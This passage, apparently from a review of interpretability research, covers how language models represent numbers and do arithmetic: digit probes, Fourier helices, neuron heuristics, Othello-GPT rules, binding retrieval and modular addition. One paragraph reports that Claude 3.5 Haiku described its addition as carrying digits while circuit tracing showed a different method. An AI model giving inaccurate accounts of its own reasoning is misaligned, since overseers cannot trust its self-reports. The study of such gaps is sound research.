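Levy and Geva kept the hypothesis that models represent numbers as digits, but tested it with a different kind of probe. Their probe maps a model's activations to a point on a circle, with digit d at 36° × d, and they trained a separate probe for each decimal place. If the hypothesis is right, 347 corresponds to three points, at 108°, 144° and 252°. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

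The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy in other bases was usually below 20%, although it was higher in base 5. The other bases are a useful control because a probe that computed the digits itself should also have succeeded in base 7 or 9. Probes that placed the whole range of numbers on a single circle recovered the number less than 1% of the time. This is weak evidence about whether the model represents magnitude, because neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18° apart.

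Next they edited the digits in Llama. On prompts like "375 + 0 =", they reversed the component along the two directions of one digit's probe in the activations after an early layer. This moves the point to the opposite side of the circle, which adds 5 to the digit modulo 10, so an edit to the tens should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and about half of the answers were close to it. Edits along a linear magnitude direction gave the intended number less than 1% of the time, and a random replacement would do so 0.1% of the time.

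The digit circles therefore have some effect on the output, but most edits did not produce the intended number. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, adding one direction per square changed the model's representation of the board almost without error. Levy and Geva also had to multiply the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may hold other representations of the same number, or that it had already passed on some of the information before the edit.

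### A helix with four periods

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. For each number a, the researchers tried to reproduce the activations at its token from nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of its angle at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call this structure a generalized helix.

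"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested how well a helix, made of a straight line and four circles, fits the activations for a number. The test ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activations with those for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer in GPT-J, the real activations raised it by 8.34 and the helix fit raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The four circles without the line achieved 82% of the real activations' effect, the nine directions along which the activations vary most achieved 74%, and a polynomial with nine terms achieved 37%.

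Overfitting is unlikely because a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the rest, and one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream impaired addition about as much as removing everything in it.

The fit was less complete on other tasks. It recovered 95% of the effect for subtracting 23, but 66% for multiplying by 1.5 and 68% for solving x − a = 0. The nine general-purpose directions did better on the last two tasks. GPT-J's representation of numbers must therefore have some structure that the helix leaves out.

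Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model adds by rotating one helix by the other. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices of a and b to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a+b, and later layers turn that helix into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts, and simulating these neurons from the helix preserved roughly 75% of their performance. They could not isolate the step in which the MLP layers combine the two angles, so they inferred the rotation from the layers' inputs and outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a+b explained less of the behaviour. They suspect that Llama uses additional methods, and other work on Llama 3 had found neurons that act more like simple rules.

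### Digits or angles?

Levy and Geva place the last digit of 47 at 252° on a circle, as do Kantamneni and Tegmark, but the two pairs disagree about the tens. Levy and Geva propose a separate circle for each digit, so all the numbers from 40 to 49 sit at 144° on the tens circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a circle with a period of 100, so the angle increases smoothly from 144° for 40 to 176.4° for 49.

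The digit probes can't show whether language models represent numbers as decimal digits, because a probe could read a digit that the network never stored separately. Suppose a network stored only each number's angle on a circle, with a full turn every 100. A probe for the tens digit could turn every angle back by 16.2°, which would put each number within 16.2° of the point for its tens digit. Those points are 36° apart, so the nearest one would always be correct if the activations had no noise.

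Levy and Geva's edit has the same problem. Half a turn changes 47 to 97 whether it adds 5 to the tens digit or 50 to the number. A better test would be to give 47 the tens component of 41. If the model stores a tens digit, nothing should change, because both numbers have a 4 there. If it stores an angle at period 100, the answer should shift towards 41. Neither paper reports this test. The closest check is by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who fitted a helix with period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3 and then placed 3, 13 and so on up to 93 on it. The number 93 fell between 89 and 95, as expected for a smooth angle, rather than at the same point as the other nineties. They judged this from a plot for GPT-J only.

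Forgotten carries don't explain most of GPT-J's addition errors. Among its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were too low by 10 and 27.9% were too high by 10. If the model added columns and sometimes forgot to carry, the low answers should come mostly from sums whose units digits add up to more than nine, but according to a statistical test they did not. The logits peaked every ten numbers, so the strongest competitors to the right answer were the numbers 10 above and 10 below it. The model might still carry and make its mistakes elsewhere.

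### Networks that do add digit by digit

The digit account fits best in small transformers trained only on addition, with one token for each digit. Quirke and Barez studied a network that adds five-digit numbers. A sum such as 11811+22222=034033 takes 18 tokens, and the important calculations happened at only 6 of them. In the algorithm they describe, the network adds the two digits in a column, checks whether the previous column produced a carry, and in some cases also checks the column before that. When they ablated the attention heads at one step, mainly one digit of the answer went wrong, and successive steps affected successive digits.

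Kruthoff found a similar division of work in two-layer networks. The first layer mostly added the digits in each column, and the second determined which columns needed a carried one and added it. He also reports suggestive evidence for the same method in three language models with about 7 billion parameters.

The hardest case for a digit algorithm is a sum like 555555555 + 444444448. Every column except the last adds up to 9, so a carry from the last column has to run through all the others. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) notes that earlier work had not causally confirmed that networks compute such a carry. In its experiment, an interchange intervention that changed only the deciding carry flipped only the answer digit that depended on that carry. Control interventions that left the carry unchanged did not flip the digit.

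These networks differ from GPT-J in size, training and tokenization. They use one token for each digit, so the input already separates 347 into 3, 4 and 7, and the network has to write its answer one digit at a time. GPT-J has a single token for every number up to 361, Pythia-6.9B up to 557 and Llama 3 up to 999. In these models, nothing about the token for 347 initially indicates that its middle digit is 4. The model can learn that only from how the number is used in text.

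Tokenization alone doesn't determine how a language model represents numbers. Mistral 7B has one token for each digit and Llama 3 8B has one for each number up to 999, but Levy and Geva's circular probes worked about equally well on both. *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors, cites work by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that receive a three-digit number as one token. If that is right, some language models process decimal places separately even when the input combines them in one token.

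### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Two of the researchers behind the 2024 filtering experiments later led a study that limits what those experiments can show. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong Fourier components at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. It found the same components in word vectors from before transformers, and in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Counting doesn't involve a network, so these components alone don't prove that a network has learned anything about remainders.

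They checked this by training networks on the same 10 billion tokens of text, then training linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe on a transformer scored 85 for remainders after division by 10. The probe on an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored at chance, even though the LSTM had a larger spike at period 10. The size of a spike depends on how far apart the averages of the ten groups of numbers are (those ending in 0, those ending in 1, and so on). The averages can be far apart while the groups overlap too much for a linear probe to separate them.

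This weakens the part of the 2024 argument that rested on spikes in the embeddings, but not the part that rested on the filtering experiments, which changed the model's answers. Fu and colleagues also trained nearly perfect probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in pre-trained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, so the general claim about language models passed the stricter test.

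Their second correction is that networks can acquire Fourier features from multi-token addition as well as from pre-training on text. They trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into three-digit pieces, the networks developed clear features at periods 2, 5 and 10. When each number was a single token, the features depended on the random seed and the training method, and the probes stayed near chance. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that each three-digit piece of the answer wraps around to 0 after 999, so the network has to learn modular addition, whereas single-token sums never wrap around. The task in the 2024 paper had single-token sums, which may be why its network trained from random weights had no Fourier features.

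The researchers also changed the base. Networks that learned to add in base 15 developed features for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16 the probes stayed at chance, which Fu and colleagues attribute to 16 not being a product of smaller numbers that share no common factor above 1. The base in which numbers are written therefore shapes what these networks learn, even though they learn periodic features rather than digits.

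Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that their number embeddings have the same 63 strongest frequencies. They also built a probe from sine waves that reads a number from 0 to 999 in one step rather than digit by digit. On numbers in ordinary sentences, it was more than 90% accurate in most layers and models. This is compatible with the failure of Levy and Geva's single-circle probe, because the newer probe combines many periods and can use the short ones to correct the imprecision of the long ones.

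Štefánik and colleagues disagree with the 2024 account of how the answer forms. Their probe could read the sum accurately earlier in the network than the conversion to logits suggested, so the answer may appear to be refined gradually partly because that conversion reads numbers badly. They also found that probes trained on bare sums worked poorly on ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both. Most of the experiments on addition used bare sums.

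When a model had multiplied or divided wrongly, the researchers then pushed its activations towards the sine pattern of the correct result. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. Because the researchers supplied the correct result, the gain shows that later layers can use the pattern, but not that a model could fix its own mistakes this way.

### How wrong was the digit guess?

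Small networks that read one digit per token do represent numbers as decimal digits, and the carry passed an interchange test. For larger language models, the decimal-digit hypothesis was partly right. These models represent the last digit, the base is ten, and the first probes already used labels close to the right ones. But the hypothesis was wrong about the form of the representation. In the best-supported account, the models represent numbers as angles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and no experiment has shown them adding column by column with a carry, as people do on paper.

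The account that language models represent numbers as angles also has gaps. The strongest interventions used numbers below 100, and in GPT-J, number representations jump at 100 along their main direction of variation. Neither a smooth magnitude nor a set of angles would produce this jump, but 100 is where written numbers go from two digits to three.

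## When does a network use many approximate rules instead of one algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute GPT-J's addition to a single method, in which the model rotates the helix for one number by the helix for the other. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied GPT-J, along with Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and instead found thousands of neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as becoming active when the answer is between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of answers that fit its rule, and the right answer usually gets the largest total increase. They call this collection of approximate rules a "bag of heuristics".

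Researchers have since made similar claims about Othello-GPT and about how language models look up facts stated earlier in a prompt. If the claims hold, any hypothesis that these networks use a single algorithm was wrong. But it is also easy to describe a network as using many rules when nobody has fully explained it.

### Rules for arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues gave the models arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers from 0 to 300 and the four basic operations. To find the circuit, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, three attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's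 performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer.

They then ranked the neurons in each of those 16 MLP layers by their effect on the answer. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5%, were enough to keep the circuit working. Most of these 3,200 neurons per operation fell into a few types.

| Type of rule | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
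| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The answer to a subtraction is a multiple of 8 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | The answer has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | In a subtraction, the neuron raises the logit of 0 |
| Several answers (division only) | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

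Approximate rules could together produce the answer to 47 + 38. As an invented example, suppose four neurons are active and each adds one point to every answer that fits its rule.

| Possible answer | Between 60 and 90 | Between 80 and 110 | Odd | Multiple of 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 84 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
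| 87 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 95 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each rule fits many wrong answers, but 85 is the only number that fits all four. If we remove the rule for odd numbers, 80, 85 and 90 tie. With a few more overlapping rules, the network could lose one and still get the answer right.

To decide whether a neuron followed a rule, Nikankin and colleagues listed all the problems the rule applied to. They then listed the same number of problems on which the neuron was most active or, for rules about the answer, on which it contributed most to the right answer. They counted a match if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. A neuron could match several rules, and 91% of neurons matched at least one.

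This threshold is strict for narrow rules and lenient for broad ones. A neuron with no preference would overlap with a rule by the share of problems the rule applies to. That is a few percent for a narrow range but 50% for "the first number is even", so a neuron with a mild preference for even numbers would pass. Each neuron also had many rules it could match, since remainders alone supply 83 for each of the two numbers and for the answer. The 91% therefore shows that most of the important neurons have a recognizable pattern, but not that the matched rule predicts how the neuron behaves.

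### Knocking out the rules

Nikankin and colleagues also ran two ablation tests. In the first, they set all the neurons for one rule at a time to zero and measured accuracy on 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems to which the rule applied, and it fell less on the others. In the second test, they worked out which rules should apply to a single problem and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons that belonged to other rules.

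Both results support the labels, since the researchers could tell from a problem alone which neurons it would need. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that removing one rule has only a modest effect because other rules support the same answer and because many neurons stay inactive on some problems that fit their rule.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" examined Pythia-6.9B at several points in training, using intermediate versions that its developers had published. The neurons that follow rules in the finished model took on those rules gradually. Even in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier method. Training might favour rules because each one improves the model's predictions a little as soon as it appears, whereas column addition is of little use until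 all its steps work. The experiment didn't test that explanation.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more organized division of labour in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. The researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute. Haiku's substitute had 30 million features, each active on few inputs and often with a recognizable meaning. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on a single prompt, then tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

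"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to compute 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95.

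For 47 + 38, the last-digit path uses only the 7 and the 8 and gets 5 from a memorized table. The other path estimates the sum, and if it places the sum between 80 and 89, the answer must be 85. The estimate can be rough because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. An estimate that is off by at most 4 is always close enough, and the estimate of 92 in the researchers' example was off by 3.

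Unlike column addition, the two-path method has no carrying step, but it still needs the information a carry provides. A number in the forties plus a number in the thirties can be anything from 70 to 88, which includes both 75 and 85, and both end in 5. The estimate therefore can't depend on the tens digits alone. It must also reflect that 47 and 38 are near the top of their tens.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how it had computed 95 in that conversation, they found the same two paths. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process. Its answer is therefore evidence of how people describe addition, which is also where researchers got their own first hypotheses about digits and carries.

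This analysis covers one problem in detail, and Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The best evidence that the last-digit path is real comes from a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The feature for 6 + 9 was active there too. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

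### One rotation or many rules?

The helix account and the rules may describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at single neurons in GPT-J and found that the inputs to the important ones rise and fall regularly as a, b or a+b increases, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron becomes active only when its input is high enough. If the input has period 10 in a+b, the neuron might be active for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6, which a researcher could label a digit pattern. An input with period 2 would look like a rule for odd or even sums, and one with period 100 like a rule for a range of sums.

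Only part of the bag of heuristics looks like the helix seen neuron by neuron. One example that Nikankin and colleagues publish, a neuron in the last layer of Llama 3 8B, fits this reading well. The answers it raises most include 63, 163, 164, 263, 363, 364, 464, 663 and 963. They label it as a pattern in the last two digits, but it could equally be one point on a circle with period 100. Another neuron in the same layer is harder to place. The ten answers it raises most are 250 to 259, which suggests a range, but it also matched the pattern for answers with a 5 in the tens place, which includes the 50s and the 150s. The multiple-of-8 neuron and the rules for remainders after division by 7, 11 or 13 don't correspond to any of the helix's four periods.

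The two accounts do differ on structure. In the helix account, a single intermediate quantity, a+b, connects the layers that add with the layers that produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues describe unrelated rules that contribute in no particular order. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that, at some layers, a helix for a+b with nine adjustable directions reproduced the effect of the last position's activations better than 27 general-purpose directions did. This is good evidence that the intermediate quantity exists, but it doesn't rule out neurons that bypass it. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the rotation method could be one of several the model uses together.

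The two groups also tested GPT-J on different problems. It got 80.5% of the sums right when the numbers were below 100 and the prompt included extra instructions, and 23% right on bare sums with numbers up to 300. Nikankin and colleagues studied the problems it solved in the second set. They also covered subtraction, multiplication and division, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it, so a good account of addition may explain little about how the model does the other three.

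Some rules have a wider use than the word "heuristic" suggests. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* (2026) describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, using Fourier features for the numbers. Like the reuse of the 6 + 9 feature in journal citations, this suggests general arithmetic machinery. If the model had only memorized unrelated facts, it would not need the number 14 to answer a question about months.

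### Rules that misfire in Othello

Othello's exact rules are known, so it is easier to tell whether a neuron's rule is approximate. Othello-GPT has to work out who owns each disc and then find the legal moves. A 2024 project looked for neuron rules behind both steps, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended that work.

Neuron 421 in layer 1 implements one rule from the first step. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". Three attention heads in layer 0 detect whether B4 appears among the earlier moves. If it does, they suppress neuron 377, which otherwise becomes active and suppresses neuron 421.

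The rule is often right, because whoever just played A4 is now the opponent and may have captured the discs next to it. But the neuron only checks that the squares are occupied. Suppose the opponent played A4 to capture discs on a diagonal, while B4 and C4 hold discs of the player about to move and D4 is empty. Nothing in that row flips, but the neuron still pushes the network towards reading B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The project found that the neuron misfires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and that the network then needs more layers to reach the correct board. Unlike a general procedure for flipping discs, the rule also doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. Across the first five layers, the probes' readings for many squares went up and down repeatedly, as we would expect if many fallible rules were pushing in different directions.

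For the second step, the project counted patterns, the lines of discs that can make a move legal. From a corner, the line can follow the row, the column or the diagonal and contain one to six opposing discs, which makes 18 patterns. The whole board has 1,036. The project found 610 neurons that each detect patterns for one square almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 board positions. (F1 is 1 if a neuron is active on all the right boards and no others.) In layers 4 to 6 alone, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns.

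These pattern neurons are not approximate in the way neuron 421 is, because Othello's rules define a move as legal if it matches any one of a list of patterns. A network that gives each pattern its own neurons is applying that definition, but in parallel instead of one line at a time. A network can therefore use many rules without those rules being approximate. In Othello-GPT, the evidence for approximation comes mainly from the step that computes the board.

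### How much of Othello-GPT do the rules explain?

Removing the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 percentage points. If ten moves are legal, the network should give each about 10%, so most of the probability remained. Removing those in the last layer raised that probability by 15 points, so those neurons suppress legal moves. According to the project, they may help even out the probabilities, because training on random games rewards the network for giving all legal moves equal probability.

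Singh and colleagues automated the search with decision trees, which predict a value from the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree used up to four questions in a row about who holds a square, whether the last move was played there, and whether that move flipped the square's disc. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with their trees, layer by layer, but did much worse when they replaced them with their average activity. This is a stronger test than ablation alone, because the network had to use the trees' outputs in place of the neurons' own.

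They also tested whether a neuron's rule was specific. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that each make it a legal move, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They removed the neurons whose trees respond to the first pattern, then compared positions containing only the first pattern with positions containing only the second.

| Effect of removing the neurons for the first pattern | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
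|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's probability | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Move falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Move falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

The neurons are therefore selective, but the network mostly did not depend on them. Without them, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about 71% of cases. Results were clearer for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, where the share of moves that fell below 1% was ten times as high with the first pattern as with the second. Even there, the average drop was only twice as large. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves that they did not find.

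### Why a finished board comes too late

A reader who commented on the 2024 project gave a reason for expecting approximate rules in Othello-GPT. A person following a game updates the board after every move, because which discs flip depends on earlier flips. A transformer can't repeat this procedure. Each position in the move list passes through the same layers, and a layer can read from earlier positions only what they had computed by the previous layer. If the board after move 20 is complete after layer 5, position 21 can't read it before layer 6, by which time the network should already have the board for move 21. Updating the board one move at a time would take new layers for each move, and the network has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

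Any information about past boards that arrives in time must therefore be unfinished. It could be a guess that is probably right, which later layers improve, but the argument doesn't show that this is the only option, as the commenter acknowledged. The argument also depends on the task. Adding two numbers doesn't involve a long chain of earlier results, so if networks use many rules for arithmetic, the reason must be something else.

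Singh and colleagues cite Maar (2025), who found circuits in the same network that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. Singh and colleagues say that these circuits are not rule-based, so their trees could not have captured them. The trees also could not capture a neuron that depends on five conditions at once. Othello-GPT therefore seems to combine local rules with a more general way of tracking flips, and the 1,135 neurons in layer 5 that the trees describe poorly should not be assumed to implement further rules.

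The two steps also don't follow the strict order that a single algorithm would require. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. The 2024 project found no sharp boundary between the steps, since the network had some information about the legal moves very early. It also found neurons whose activity depends mainly on the number of moves played. Corners and edges are more likely to be legal late in the game, so such a neuron could improve the predictions without any information about the board. Nobody has shown that these neurons explain why the moves are sometimes ready before the board.

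### Three ways to look up who loves pie

A language model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" can answer the question "Who loves pie?". Researchers call the link between Ann and pie a binding. Models were usually thought to retrieve the answer by position, finding that pie is in the second pair and then fetching the name from that pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) proposed two further mechanisms in *Mixing Mechanisms*. In the lexical mechanism, the model looks for the pair that contains "pie". In the reflexive mechanism, the model holds a pointer to the answer, which an earlier step has already found.

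One reason for the seemingly roundabout reflexive mechanism is that each position can read only earlier text. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can hold information about Tim, but the position of "Tim" can't hold information about tea. So a model asked who loves tea can't find the answer by looking for a name marked with "tea".

One interchange intervention distinguished the three mechanisms. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The intervention copied the residual stream at the last position from the source run into the original run, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

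| What the copied activations carry | Answer on the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Tea |
| The position of the pair (second) | Jam |
| The word in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |

Each account predicts a different answer in this design, which avoids the problem of tidy examples such as the swap from (5,3,8) in the adding network. Earlier studies had either supported the positional account using lists of only two or three groups, where all or most groups are first or last, or found that it predicted behaviour poorly in lists of seven.

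Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, position determined the answer almost alone for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the model represented position imprecisely. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence in the middle. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive one when it asked for the first. The pattern recurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, although the researchers ran all ten tasks on only two of them.

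A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would produce the same result in this test, so researchers ran another one. They changed the source prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word absent from the original prompt. If the copied activations had contained the answer, the model would have said "cod". It didn't when they copied activations at the layer before retrieval, but it did when they copied them one layer later. The earlier activations therefore held a pointer to a word that wasn't in the original prompt.

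They also wrote a formula for how the three mechanisms combine to give each item in the list a score. Position contributes a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add a bonus to one item. They fitted the weights to 70% of their 8,000 averaged results and compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities on held-out results, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The formula scored 0.95 on average. The positional account, which puts all the probability on one item, scored 0.44, and a formula that gives every item the same probability scored 0.50.

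The gap between 0.44 and 0.95 exaggerates the need for three mechanisms, because a prediction that puts all its probability on one item scores badly whenever the real probabilities are spread out. The better comparison with 0.95 is a bell curve for position alone, which scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. Adding the other two mechanisms still improved the predictions a good deal, and removing any one of the three lowered the score, though sometimes by only 0.01.

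### What would count against "many rules"?

Of these cases, retrieval supports the idea best, because the researchers named the rules, stated how they combine and used the combination to predict results on held-out data. A failure there would have disproved the claim. The decision trees in Othello-GPT passed a similar but weaker test when they replaced neurons. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons in both of their knock-out tests instead of replacing them with the rules, and the helix account predicts similar results. A neuron that reads a wave with period 2 and favours odd sums should matter more for odd sums than for even ones, whether we call it a heuristic or part of a rotation.

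Their analysis of errors was also a weak test of the idea. They first guessed that Llama 3 8B gets a problem wrong when too few rules apply to it. But in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average. They then found that these neurons raised the logit of the correct answer slightly more on problems the model had solved. That fits rules that are present but weak, but it would also fit almost any account in which the model's mistakes arise in the layers that produce the answer. Imperfect accuracy doesn't rule out a single algorithm either, because a model could run one on noisy numbers and sometimes miss by 10, as GPT-J does.

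Nikankin and colleagues could not match 9% of the important neurons to any rule, and they suggest that people might also recognize these as heuristics if they understood the neurons' patterns better. They may be right, but if we assume this, neurons that fit no rule can't count as evidence against the "bag of heuristics" explanation. Without some limit on what qualifies as a rule, that explanation would fit any network whose neurons do different things.

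Swapping the representation of one sum for another could provide evidence against independent rules. If a+b is a single intermediate quantity, replacing its representation with that of another sum should change the answer to that other sum on nearly every problem, including problems where the two sums use different rules. The rules would then be parts of one algorithm. If the answer often landed between the two sums, or had the last digit of the new sum but the approximate size of the old one, separate paths would be the better description. The 1998 result for *Polymer* fits separate paths, since changing one feature altered the last digit and left the rest of the year unchanged.

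Even a clear result would depend on the variables researchers use to describe the rules. Describing neuron 1393 in Othello-GPT seemed to take two opposite rules until Nanda labelled discs by owner instead of colour. The last-layer neuron in Llama that raises 63, 163, 263 and 363 corresponds to several separate ranges if numbers are treated as magnitudes, but to a single direction on a circle if they are treated as angles. Nikankin and colleagues list their human-made rule types as a limitation, and better variables could reduce the number of rules they found.

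## Why has modular addition received several different explanations?

It is hard to tell whether a language model adds with one algorithm or many rules, partly because such models do so much else. Modular addition is a much smaller problem, and small networks learn it perfectly, yet between 2023 and 2025 researchers published five accounts of how these networks do it. In all five, the network places numbers on circles, as GPT-J does. The accounts differ on how the network combines two numbers, and on whether different networks do so in different ways.

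### A task small enough to check completely

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p, called the modulus, and is written (a + b) mod p. On a clock, for example, p = 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives a and b as arbitrary tokens, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6, and has to choose one of p answers.

Modular addition became a standard test case because small transformers that learn it show grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. A network soon gets all its training examples right while failing on new ones. Much later, with no change to the training, it learns to answer the new ones too. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what happens inside a network during that delay. They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers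 for the modulus p = 113. The networks learned to answer the remaining pairs after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

Researchers can run a modular addition network on every possible input and compare its activations with exact formulas. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the set-up as widely used for studying grokking, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls it one of the first clear examples of a general addition circuit.

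### Adding the angles: the Clock

The algorithm that Nanda and Chan's team proposed is the Clock, the same addition of angles that gave 85 for 47 + 38. For a frequency k, let w = 360° × k/p. The network then works in three steps:

1. The embeddings store a and b as Fourier features, at the angles wa and wb on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers compute the cosine and sine of w(a+b) from products, using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
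3. The output weights give each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)) and add these up over several frequencies.

The cosine in the last step is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other answer. On a single circle, the closest wrong answer is only 3.2° from the right one, so its cosine is 0.998. The network therefore used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with its own circle, and a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

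To test this, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss, the error that training reduces. The unmodified network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas in sines and cosines of one frequency each | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that depend on w(a+b) | Falls by 77% |
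| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the 10 directions in the MLP activations that hold the cosine and sine of w(a+b) for each frequency | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those 10 directions | Rises to 5.27, worse than random guessing |

They also fitted the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines from the last step, which explained 95% of their variance.

This is strong evidence about what the MLP layer produces and how the output weights use it, but much weaker evidence about the middle step. A formula can match a neuron's activity without showing how the weights produce that activity, and the team attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together.

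### Averaging the positions: the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One used standard attention, which scales the information it copies by a weight that depends on the tokens, so it can multiply one input by another. The other used constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, so it can only add inputs.

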